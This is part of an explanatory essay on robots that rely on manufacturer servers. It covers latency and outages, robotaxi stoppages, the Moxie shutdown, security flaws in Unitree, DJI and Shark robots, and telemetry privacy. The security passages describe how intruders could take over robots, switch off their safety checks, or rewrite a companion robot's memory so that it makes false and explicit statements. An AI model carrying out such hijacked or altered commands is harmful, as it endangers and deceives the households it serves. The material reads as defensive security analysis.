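$$\text{average age of the picture} = \frac{H-1}{2} + L \ \text{steps}$$

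If a robot executes movements in batches of five, with each movement lasting 50 milliseconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds equals two steps. The information the robot acts on is then four steps old on average, or 200 milliseconds, which is twice the quoted delay. If the robot stops to wait for each batch, the pauses also spoil tasks that need continuous motion.

Wen and colleagues note that when only the robot moves, delay makes a job take longer but doesn't directly make it fail. That applies to a robot working at a dishwasher, but not to one near a toddler, who can move during the delay.

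Delay can also make the robot's movements unstable. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes robot arms that received their movements in batches from a server on the local network. When the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, an older method of blending one batch into the next made an arm swing so violently that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

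Newer methods cope much better with delay. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four of them in simulation. With no correction, the success rate on one set of tasks fell from about 61% to 10–12% when the delay reached 20 control steps, or 400 milliseconds for a robot that takes 50 steps a second. With A2C2, the best method at that delay, it fell only from about 70% to 58%. A2C2 uses a small extra model to adjust every movement to the latest camera image.

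Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, tried a related idea on a physical arm. A large cloud model works out what the job requires, and a small model on the robot combines the cloud model's latest output with the current camera image. With one second of artificial delay, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with still objects and 70% with moving ones. VLASH, one of the methods Agouzoul compared, failed every time. There were only ten trials of each kind, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

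Both approaches need a fast model that processes the current image and runs on or very near the robot. Splitting a VLA between a server and the robot doesn't necessarily make it faster. Jiang and colleagues estimate that splitting π0 this way would usually be slower than running it all on the robot, because the intermediate data alone would take 258 milliseconds to arrive over 5G.

### Why a plan can wait

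Suppose a robot needs 30 seconds to fetch a cup and makes 20 movements a second, or 600 in all. A server takes half a second to run a check, however many movements it covers. If the server checks the whole plan once, the robot starts half a second late. If the robot waits for approval before each movement, the checks add 300 seconds, and fetching the cup takes five and a half minutes. Checking movements in one-second batches adds 15 seconds. The robot could keep moving during each check to avoid waiting, but at 1 metre per second it would travel half a metre before learning that a movement was unsafe.

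Plan-level decisions can therefore take much longer than half a second. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), models decided where a drone should make an unplanned landing. Cloud models took 3.8 to 25.8 seconds on average, and a model on the local network took 8.6. The paper counts anything under 30 seconds as reasonable. A hovering drone may have that long, and so does a robot standing at a kitchen counter.

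The drawback is that approval gets out of date as the scene changes. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) describes the same problem in navigation aids for blind people. One system, Glimpse, kept following known objects on the device while it waited for a server, but it needed at least one round trip to identify a new object. Another system's round trips took 570 to 650 milliseconds, long enough for a walking person to cover about half a metre. Designers eventually moved the models onto the device.

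A server can also send movements before the robot needs them. In *Speculative Policy Orchestration*, the cloud predicts the next several steps and the robot checks each one before carrying it out. If a step looks unsafe, the robot blocks it and requests a new prediction. This keeps ordinary delays from interrupting the robot, but the robot still runs out of steps when the connection drops.

### Losing the connection altogether

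A robot that tolerates delay well may not detect that it has lost contact with the server. Peng and colleagues' robot never waits for the cloud and uses the latest output it has, however old. In an outage, that rule alone would keep the robot acting on the server's last output indefinitely. If the server also supplied the safety check, the robot would fail open, continuing to operate without a current check, though nobody had chosen that behavior. Ando proposes giving each output an expiry time, which would prevent this.

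Failing closed is harder to define, because there is more than one way to stop a machine, and the right one depends on the robot. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping under control with the power left on.

Almost any way of stopping is acceptable for a robot vacuum, because it sits on the floor and the likely harm is a dirty carpet or somebody tripping over it. Failing open, which means cleaning through the outage, is also tolerable because the vacuum avoids obstacles with its own sensors and is too weak to do much damage. Continuing to clean is probably better for everyone than stopping.

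An arm holding a pan of hot water needs more care. Cutting the power could drop the arm or the pan, unless brakes lock the joints and the gripper stays shut without power. The arms in Wen and colleagues' simulations hold their position and grip while they wait for an answer. That works for a tenth of a second, but after a 20-minute outage the arm would still be holding the pan in the air. It needs an on-board routine for putting things down and some way to tell whether the table underneath is clear. Failing open is no better if the arm then pours the water onto somebody's hand.

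A walking humanoid falls if it cuts power to its legs, so in an outage it has to refuse new work and move somewhere it can sit or kneel before its motors turn off. But if it is halfway through lifting someone out of bed, finishing the lift could be safer than stopping. When the server approves a job, it could also approve a way to abandon that job, so the robot would already have instructions when an outage happened.

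The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires a machine with cable-less controls to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct signals, including when communication is lost. This rule suits a radio-controlled crane better than a robot that steers itself and only sends its plans to a server for approval. It is less clear how the rule applies to such a robot, and an automatic stop could make a humanoid fall on someone. Kim and colleagues place robot safety standards among the methods that enforce physical limits and can't recognise dangers that depend on context. A manufacturer could follow a stopping rule of this kind and still have to decide whether a robot may carry knives when it can't reach the server that checks its plans.

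### Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

The best evidence on how whole fleets behave comes from robotaxis. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed several cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

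Waymo didn't publish how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so the 7,000 crossings can't be turned into a failure rate. But its account makes clear that the cars could drive and were held up waiting for answers to their confirmation requests. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to move part of the decision back on board by giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross more decisively.

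Even a quick answer from a remote operator wouldn't have freed every car. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to move particular cars first. That is hard if the remote assistance service handles each car separately.

The stoppage in Wuhan, in central China, was more sudden. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, Reuters (2026) reported. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. Police reported no injuries.

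Nobody has publicly established why the cars in Wuhan stopped. The police called it a "system failure". EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, but that Baidu had made no official statement. A lost connection is therefore unproven as the cause, but the incident is still good evidence that a single fault can stop a hundred machines within a short time, and that stopping on the spot is not safe everywhere, since some of the cars stopped on elevated highways. By late April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

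### Why everyone asks at once

A central service can share its staff or computers among many robots because they don't usually all need help at the same moment. An emergency removes that advantage. If $N$ robots each send $r$ requests an hour and the service can answer $c$ an hour, then whenever demand exceeds capacity:

$$\text{growth of the backlog per hour} = N r - c$$

Suppose a fleet has 500 cars that each ask for help once an hour, and a team that can answer 1,200 requests an hour, more than twice the capacity it needs. If a power cut makes each car ask six times an hour, requests rise to 3,000 an hour and the backlog grows by 1,800 an hour. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Cars that are waiting block other cars, which then need help too.

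Requests to a shared server queue in the same way. In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), a single robot got answers in about 50 milliseconds. When 16 robots shared a server, one serving system's median response time reached 505 milliseconds, although nothing was wrong with the network. Better scheduling helps to a point. In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) used one graphics card to run ten arms that sorted Lego bricks. Their scheduler predicted which arms would soon run out of movements and gave priority to those that most needed new ones, which raised the total number of bricks sorted by up to 18%. It couldn't add capacity, so in some tests the arms with urgent jobs gained at the expense of the others.

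The event that causes the extra requests can also reduce the service's ability to answer them. A power cut that turns off traffic lights may also take out phone masts and home routers. When a crashed server restarts, every robot reconnects at once, and all the permissions that expired during the outage need renewing. A manufacturer can spread the reconnections over several minutes and keep spare capacity, but paying for computers that sit idle on ordinary days costs more than letting robots handle more situations alone.

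After the San Francisco power cut, Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. It would be simple to test household robots in a similar way by disconnecting a few thousand of them at once, with their owners' agreement, and recording what they do.

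Like robotaxis, household robots share software and a central service, so one fault can reach all of them. But stopping is usually much safer indoors than on a road, because a robot that freezes in a kitchen doesn't block an ambulance, get hit from behind at speed, or hold up robots in other homes.

The home is harder in other respects. Waymo's cars drive themselves and need help only occasionally, whereas a robot with a hosted planner needs the server for every new job. People might also want more from a robot than usual during a power cut, such as finding a torch or helping someone down the stairs when the lift isn't working.

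### When the company closes

An outage normally ends. If the manufacturer goes out of business, a robot that fails closed may never start again.

Moxie, a $799 talking robot sold to help children with social and emotional skills, nearly stopped working when its maker failed. Embodied, an American start-up, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. AppleInsider complained that the robots would stop working entirely, without even a limited standby mode. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* had reported that 90% of Moxie's processing took place on the robot, but losing the other 10% would evidently have been enough to make it useless. The share of computing done on board is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot can work alone.

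Parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees, and others proposed publishing the technology or buying the company, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. OSnews reported that some of Embodied's former technical staff instead wrote OpenMoxie, a replacement server that owners could run on their own computers.

Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners that the company's servers would close by January 30, 2025. To keep a Moxie robot working, they had to install one last update from Embodied and then set up a replacement server themselves. An owner who didn't install the update before the servers closed would presumably have had nowhere to get it. The notice referred owners to a Reddit group and a TikTok video for help.

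The notice says that Embodied would provide no maintenance, updates or patches, and that owners assumed "full responsibility" for operating the server. It doesn't mention content filters, but owners were almost certainly responsible for those too. In practice, control over what Moxie could say to a child passed to whoever ran the software, usually a parent. If that parent connected it to a commercial language model, the model's own refusals would still apply, but Embodied would have no role in them.

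The company had wanted the opposite. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, had told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't want people "haphazardly putting content on the robot", because of the responsibility involved in helping children. Most parents who went to the trouble of running a server were probably careful. But the company had kept control to protect children, and it could keep that control only while it could pay for its servers.

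Closing the servers without a replacement would also have had a downside. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su use the shutdown as a case study of how abruptly a product's end can break the bond between a person and a robot. They argue that companies design the beginning of that relationship carefully but give the end far less attention.

Moxie can't walk or carry a knife, so its owners could take over its server without putting anyone in physical danger. A humanoid maker that shut down would have a harder choice. It could let every robot stop working for good, or give owners the software that decides what their robots may do. It could also use its last update to install a locked plan check on each robot. This would keep some protection in place, but nobody would be left to correct the check's mistakes or repair the lock.

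## Whether the manufacturer's connection creates more danger than it removes

An intruder who gets into a manufacturer's connection may be able to do more than shut the robots down. Since 2025, security researchers have found faults that would have let strangers look through the cameras of thousands of home robots, and in some cases drive the robots. Some of these faults were on the manufacturers' servers, and others were in the robots' own Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, which a nearby attacker can reach without a server. A robot under local control could still have the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi faults, so only the server faults are evidence against tethering.

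Most of the evidence comes from researchers who reported security flaws instead of exploiting them. It is good evidence of what attackers could do, but not of how often they do it. Keller (2026), in *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots*, also notes a real case in which hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 and misused their speakers. Keller doesn't identify the fault they used, so the case doesn't help to compare servers with on-board software.

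### The tunnel in the Unitree Go1

The Go1 is a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. According to CyberInsider, all three versions, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, came with a remote-access tunnel, a connection that a device opens from inside the owner's network and that someone outside can use to reach it. A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the home, but it allows this one because the robot starts it from inside.

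The tunnel service, CloudSail, is a commercial product for managing industrial equipment remotely. According to the official disclosure, AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), it started whenever the robot did. Unitree's documentation didn't mention it, and nobody asked owners whether they wanted it. Whether or not anyone put it there on purpose, that makes it a backdoor, an undisclosed way to access the robot that bypasses the owner's control.

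Anyone with the access key to the service could watch a connected robot's camera without logging in. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that they also needed the robot's password to control it fully, which was easy to get if the owner had kept the factory setting. They could also use the robot's network access to try to reach the owner's other devices. For a household, a stranger getting into the family's laptops might be worse than one controlling the robot dog.

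Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who discovered the tunnel, found that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point. Only two were active when they looked, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. An intruder at that moment could therefore have reached far fewer than 1,919 robots. AHA! gave the flaw a provisional severity score of 6.1 out of 10, which is moderate because an attacker needs a key.

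On December 2, 2023, Unitree received a warning on Twitter about a suspected backdoor. The researchers published their findings on March 21, 2025, and emailed the company the next day. Unitree revoked the key on March 23, almost 16 months after the warning, without announcing it. AHA! issued the official disclosure on March 27.

Revoking the key locked out the people who had it, but the tunnel software stayed on every robot and would accept a new key if Unitree issued one. AHA! therefore advised owners to disable the software, which they could do only because they could log in to the robot's computer as administrators. If Unitree had locked owners out of that computer, as a manufacturer might do to protect a safety check, the owners would have had to disconnect the robot or trust Unitree not to issue another key.

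In a reply quoted by Axios, Unitree blamed hackers who had "illegally obtained the management key" and used it to change data and programs on customers' machines. It added that it had shut down the service, that newer models were unaffected, and that such services are a "common feature among many robots on the market". But this reply supports the main criticism, because it means one stolen key was enough to reach customers' robots. If Unitree is right about other manufacturers, their robots may have the same weakness.

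John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the backdoor "intentional". Makris was less sure, and told Axios that it could have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". The researchers also found an unfinished payment page, which would fit a remote-control service that Unitree planned but never launched, though they wondered whether the page was just an excuse. The evidence doesn't settle what Unitree intended. That affects how far customers should trust the company, but someone with a stolen key could have used the backdoor whether or not it was intentional.

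### Servers that opened other people's robots

A server must check who is connecting to it (authentication) and which robots that person may use (authorisation). Two robot vacuum makers got authorisation wrong.

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, built an app to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The app used his own vacuum's credentials, but DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The server carrying messages between the vacuums and DJI didn't restrict each login to its own robot (DroneXL, 2026). DJI had encrypted the messages on their way to the server, but this didn't protect them from Azdoufal, because the server let his login read them.

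Azdoufal could see through the cameras, listen through the microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneXL had earlier described the Romo as private by design because it stored room maps on the vacuum instead of in the cloud. Local storage gave little protection while the vacuum answered requests from a badly configured server.

The evidence that he could control movement is weaker. Azdoufal said he could drive the vacuums and had tested his access with a friend, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. A social media post quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) also lists control of movement, and puts the number of robots above 10,000. That figure may include DJI's power stations, which used the same servers. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* mentions only a "backend validation issue"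 and says the company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

SharkNinja, an American appliance maker, made a similar mistake with its Shark vacuums. A researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and extracted the digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), the certificate should have worked only for that vacuum, but it could also be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. An attacker would have needed physical access to only one vacuum, which they could buy, to attack the others remotely.

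The evidence that an attacker could control movement is stronger for Shark than for DJI. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the researcher tokay0 used one Shark vacuum's certificate to run commands on a second vacuum, which tokay0 also owned, and demonstrated control of a vacuum's movement. An attacker could also have obtained the map of the home, the Wi-Fi password and, on models with a camera, live video.

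During 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. About 44% of the devices (673,816) sent a response associated with the command feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) points out that tokay0 observed these devices without trying to take them over. The count is therefore an estimate of how many devices an attacker might have controlled. There is no public evidence that anyone attacked Shark's customers.

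Energize Lab's servers exposed more intimate information. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that Azdoufal had gained access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko companion robots. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. One reporter's Eiliko had said, "Your secrets are safe with me," in a conversation whose transcript Azdoufal obtained within minutes.

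Azdoufal also took control of what the robot remembered and said, which *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) describes as hijacking its personality. The reporter's Eiliko claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash. Some safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car. After a later change, however, it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to every robot at once. None of the reported demonstrations involved movement.

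A more capable robot with an altered memory could hurt someone even if the intruder never sent it a movement command. If an intruder deleted a note that a child is allergic to peanuts, the robot might make the child a peanut butter sandwich when asked for a snack, and a plan check that relies on the same notes would approve it. An intruder who can change a robot's data, rather than only read it, may therefore threaten people's physical safety as well as their privacy.

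### Faults that need no server

Disconnecting a robot from its manufacturer's servers doesn't secure it if strangers can still reach it by radio. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners of Unitree robots use to set up Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave an attacker within range complete control of the software on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The attack didn't involve Unitree's servers, and one infected robot could infect others nearby.

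Six months earlier, Unitree had said that the Go1's tunnel flaw didn't affect its Go2 or its humanoids. But those models turned out to have the Bluetooth flaw, which GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, traces to firmware that several of the company's robots share. Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July, two months after they first contacted it. On September 29, after the researchers went public, it announced that most of the fixes were ready and would reach customers soon.

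A Bluetooth attack disclosed in August 2026 used the manufacturer's cloud. The researcher Olivier Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud service would give anyone with a Unitree account the secret key to someone else's G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, without checking who owned the robot. An attacker within Bluetooth range could combine that key with faults in the robot to take over the computer that controls its movement, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The danger therefore came partly from the cloud connection and partly from the robot. Laflamme also found a separate attack through the robot's local network that didn't depend on the cloud.

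*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports Laflamme's warning that an attacker could turn off collision detection and other safety checks on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). The attacker could also switch off an on-board plan check in the same way. A server-side check wouldn't help if the attacker could bypass the server and send commands straight to the motors. Force and speed limits would offer better protection if they ran on separate hardware that the main computer couldn't change.

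Another local fault was found in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it without a login, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Spain's cyber security agency has reported no fix.

The same article describes a database of publicly disclosed flaws, launched in December 2026. Of its 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user. This figure doesn't distinguish attacks through a manufacturer's server from direct attacks on a robot, so it can't show how many came from a cloud tether. The database's contents also depend on which robots people test. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its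 robots are affordable and easy to get.

### Comparing a breach with a hundred altered robots

Nobody has measured how often owners remove a robot's plan check or how often intruders break into a robot maker's servers. Invented numbers can still show how the risks differ. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 robots. If the checks run locally and 1% of owners remove them, 100 robots are unchecked. If the manufacturer instead has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every robot, the average number exposed per year is the same:

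$$\text{owners: } 10{,}000 \times 1\% = 100 \qquad \text{breach: } 1\% \times 10{,}000 = 100$$

The averages hide a large difference in how the harm arrives. If owners decide independently, the number of unchecked robots will almost always be between 70 and 130. A breach exposes no robots in 99 years out of 100, on average, and all 10,000 in the other. For $N$ robots and a probability $p$, the standard deviations, which measure how far results typically fall from the average, are:

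$$\sigma_{\text{owners}} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 10 \qquad \sigma_{\text{breach}} = N\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 995$$

The breach figure is $\sqrt{N}$ times as large, or 100 times for the 10,000 robots here. With a million robots, it would be 1,000 times as large. A manufacturer that sells more robots therefore has more to lose from a single mistake on its servers, even if the chance of a breach stays the same.

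A breach also puts the robots under a stranger's control. An owner who removes a safety check mainly endangers people in or near one home, and many such owners only want the robot to finish a chore. An intruder could make thousands of robots act on the same night, in homes where nobody had chosen to take a risk. Emergency services would find that much harder to handle than the same number of incidents spread over decades.

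On the other hand, a removed check may stay off for years, while a manufacturer might end a breach within days. In a year, 100 unchecked robots add up to 36,500 robot-days. If a breach lasts three days, another invented figure, the average is:

$$1\% \times 10{,}000 \times 3 = 300 \text{ robot-days a year}$$

By this measure, the two risks are equal if a day under an intruder's control is about 120 times as harmful as a day without the check. That could be true of an intruder who wants to injure people, but it is less likely of one who wants pictures or a Wi-Fi password. Exposing 10,000 homes would still be a serious harm.

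The calculation also assumes that owners act independently. If somebody releases an easy tool for removing the check and 20% of owners use it, 2,000 robots will be unchecked, possibly within a week. Local control can therefore also produce sudden, widespread failures, though each owner would still control their own robot.

Moving a check onto the robot removes the risk of a server breach only if the manufacturer also cuts the robot's other connections. CyberInsider reports that Shark's cloud service handles jobs such as remote control and scheduling, and the DJI fault involved the company's phone app. Both companies exposed their customers through connections used for purposes other than safety checks. Adding a plan check may add little danger if a robot already relies on the manufacturer's server for its app and updates. A robot that would otherwise work offline takes on all the risk of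 a new connection, so the check must remove more danger than that connection creates.

### Repairing every robot at once

A manufacturer can often repair a server fault without touching any robots. DJI fixed the main Romo fault on February 8 and 10, 2026, with automatic updates that required no action from owners. SharkNinja corrected its certificate permissions in the cloud on July 20 (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*).

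But a manufacturer that can repair a fault quickly doesn't always do so. SharkNinja had known about its fault since March, and fixed it a week after tokay0 went public. DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the Romo fault, but shortly afterward Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him. According to DroneXL, DJI hadn't applied the first patch to all of its servers, and at least one other flaw was still open on February 17.

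In July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported an attack on the G1 EDU, Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud. That stopped the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, but someone who already had a robot's key could still use the remaining faults. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released new firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the whole attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it. The cloud repair protected every robot from anyone who didn't already have its key, while the firmware can protect only robots that have it installed.

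Central repair is a better argument for the tether when the fault is in the robot itself, as with the 2025 Bluetooth flaw, than when it is in the server, since a robot with no server wouldn't have had a server fault. A connected robot can receive the fix automatically, while an offline robot will keep the flaw until somebody learns of it and installs the update by hand, which many people may never do. Of the 255 robot flaws in the new database, only 127, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

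A robot could get these repairs by connecting briefly, with the owner's permission, to download an update and running offline the rest of the time. This would slow down urgent repairs but give an intruder much less time to use the connection.

### A narrow channel instead of a tunnel

The Go1's tunnel let someone outside use the robot's computer for almost anything, including reaching the rest of the home network. A safety check needs much less access. The robot could open a connection, send a proposed plan and reject any incoming message other than "allow" or "refuse". The manufacturer could document this channel so that outsiders know what to test.

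The channel also needs authentication and authorisation. DJI's server authenticated Azdoufal, then gave him access to other people's vacuums. Edwin Shuttleworth, a security tester whom Rogerson quotes, called the Shark case "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Each robot's credentials should work only for that robot, so that someone who takes one apart can't use what they find to access the others. This is practical even for a cheap appliance: according to CyberInsider, tokay0 found that a Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions than the newer one.

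Even with a narrow channel, an intruder could get into the server. What they could do would then depend on what the robot accepts from it:

| What the robot accepts | What an intruder on the server could do | How well it restrains an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lease renewals | Stop robots, or keep a banned one running | Weakly, without a hardware lock |
| "Allow" or "refuse" for a plan | Stop robots, or approve dangerous plans that they propose | Weakly, without a hardware lock |
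| Plans or movements | Make robots do anything their on-board limits permit | Until the owner finds a substitute |
| Software updates | Replace the robot's software, unless a separate signature check blocks it | Can restore a removed check while the robot stays connected |
| A general tunnel | Use the robot's computer and try to reach other devices in the home | Can restore a removed check while the robot stays connected |

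The table shows a trade-off. Without a hardware lock, a manufacturer can restrain an owner better by supplying the robot's plans or movements than by approving them, but an intruder could then send plans or movements to every robot. If the manufacturer only checks plans, an intruder could switch off that check everywhere but would still need someone, or the robot's own planner, to propose something dangerous. Every robot would then be in roughly the same position as one whose owner has removed a local check.

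A hardware lock would let the manufacturer enforce a simple refusal without gaining the power to steer the robot. But it could also stop owners from protecting themselves. Mayoral-Vilches said of Unitree's robots, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." A lock that covered only the plan check, and let owners turn off network services, would avoid some of this problem. But it would also have to keep the robot from moving when the owner disconnected it from the check, which brings back the danger of outages.

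Updates are the hardest part of the connection to restrict, because even a small security fix may have to change important software. The usual protection is a digital signature, which the robot checks before installing an update. If the manufacturer keeps the signing key away from its ordinary servers, an intruder on those servers can't produce an update that the robot will accept. GCVE (2026) describes a hard-coded cryptographic key in the update system for all of Unitree's products as of February 26, 2026. Nobody had publicly documented a way to install altered firmware without the owner's knowledge, but a key built into the products is poor protection for updates that can replace a robot's safety checks.

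For a household robot that already needs updates, a narrow plan check probably removes more danger than it adds, as long as the robot's on-board limits still work when the server is compromised. A general tunnel is much harder to justify, because it would expose every customer's home to restrain a small number of owners, and those most determined to cause harm could disconnect it.

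## What the manufacturer sees and how it uses its control

An intruder can do little with a server that can only approve or refuse a robot's plans, but the robot still has to send that server information about the home. The manufacturer receives this information even if nobody ever breaks into the server. It also decides when to use its control over the robot and when to give up that control.

### What a remote check has to see

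To renew a lease, a server only needs to know which robot sent the request. Serving a VLA requires far more data from the robot, because the model computes each batch of movements from new camera images. If each batch covered 1.6 seconds, the robot would have to send at least 38 images a minute from every camera the model uses while it was working.

A plan check like RoboGuard's needs only a text map of the home, where an entry might read "bedroom: bed, wheelchair, insulin, one adult". The map leaves out the adult's face, the letters on the desk and whether anyone is dressed. It still reveals a disability and an illness, and a month of these maps would show when people get up, go out and have visitors.

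| What the server does | What it must receive | What the manufacturer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Renews a lease | The robot's identity | When the robot is on and connected |
| Checks a plan | The plan and a text description of the scene | Rooms, belongings, who is present and what they ask for |
| Plans the task | The instruction and some camera images | All of that, plus faces, papers and anything else in view |
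| Supplies movements | A steady supply of camera images | Nearly everything the robot sees while it works |

The manufacturer could ask for vaguer descriptions, but then the check would miss more hazards. If the robot reports "fruit" and "person" instead of "uncut blueberry" and "one-year-old", the server can't detect the choking hazard. The details that make an ordinary action dangerous, such as someone's age, frailty or medicines, are often the ones people most want to keep private.

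A text-only check also needs a vision model in the home to turn camera images into words. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment by CIIRC, a Czech university institute, recommends running the speech, vision and language models on a local computer, partly because sending raw video to the cloud is a privacy risk. An owner whose computer can run all these models could probably run the plan check on it too. The server would then add only a check that the owner can't alter, or perhaps a better model.

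How long the manufacturer keeps the data also matters. A server could delete each map as soon as it has answered the request, but a manufacturer that wants to spot the same odd request in many homes has to keep some records. It could keep the requests and its answers and delete the maps, which would preserve most of the benefit of keeping records.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep more data. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem*, an opinion paper about robots at industrial sites, points out that what a robot perceives on one customer's premises can train the models its maker sells to other customers. The paper also notes that General Motors passed records of hard braking and late-night driving to data brokers, who sold them to insurers. Some drivers found out only when their premiums rose. Robot manufacturers could pass on records collected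 for safety in the same way unless a contract or a law prevents it.

### What left the Unitree G1

The most detailed public evidence about a humanoid's telemetry (the data it sends its manufacturer about its state or surroundings) comes from the security company Alias Robotics and concerns the Unitree G1. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes intercepting the robot's messages just before it encrypted them, for ten minutes on September 9, 2025.

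The robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. It listed the battery's charge, voltages and temperatures, the body's tilt and heading, the joints' positions and temperatures, the running programs, and the computer's load. It contained no images or audio.

The summary at the front of the same report makes the stronger claim that the robot sends out "audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data". For the first three, Mayoral-Vilches found only that streams of sound, video and laser-scanner data circulate inside the robot, where they are available "for potential transmission", and that the robot has software that could send video to an Amazon cloud service. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), states more plainly that their limited inspection of the telemetry "didn't allow us to confirm" surveillance through these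 channels.

The amount of data also counts against continuous video. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, which is an average of:

$$\frac{187{,}378 \times 8}{600} \approx 2{,}500 \text{ bits per second}$$

The robot sent far too little data for live video, and less than a mobile phone normally uses for speech. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for this connection, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes, roughly 400 times the amount counted. The higher figure probably describes the speed of individual packets rather than a steady flow.

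This arithmetic doesn't rule out that the robot sent audio or video. Two or three status reports would account for only about 14,000 of the bytes, so the connection carried other traffic too. The robot also had a separate connection for its voice chat, and it might send video only when someone asks for it. The recording does show that the G1 regularly reported its own condition and had the equipment to report much more.

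Later accounts have blurred the difference between what the G1 sends and what it could send. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) says Alias Robotics alleged that the robot regularly transmitted audio, video and location data. IEEE Spectrum was more careful, writing that the telemetry "could potentially include" audio, visual and spatial data.

Unitree replied on September 29, 2025. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots are designed for offline use and go online only when a customer sets up and authorises the connection. Once connected, a robot may send "basic product information", such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree said it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

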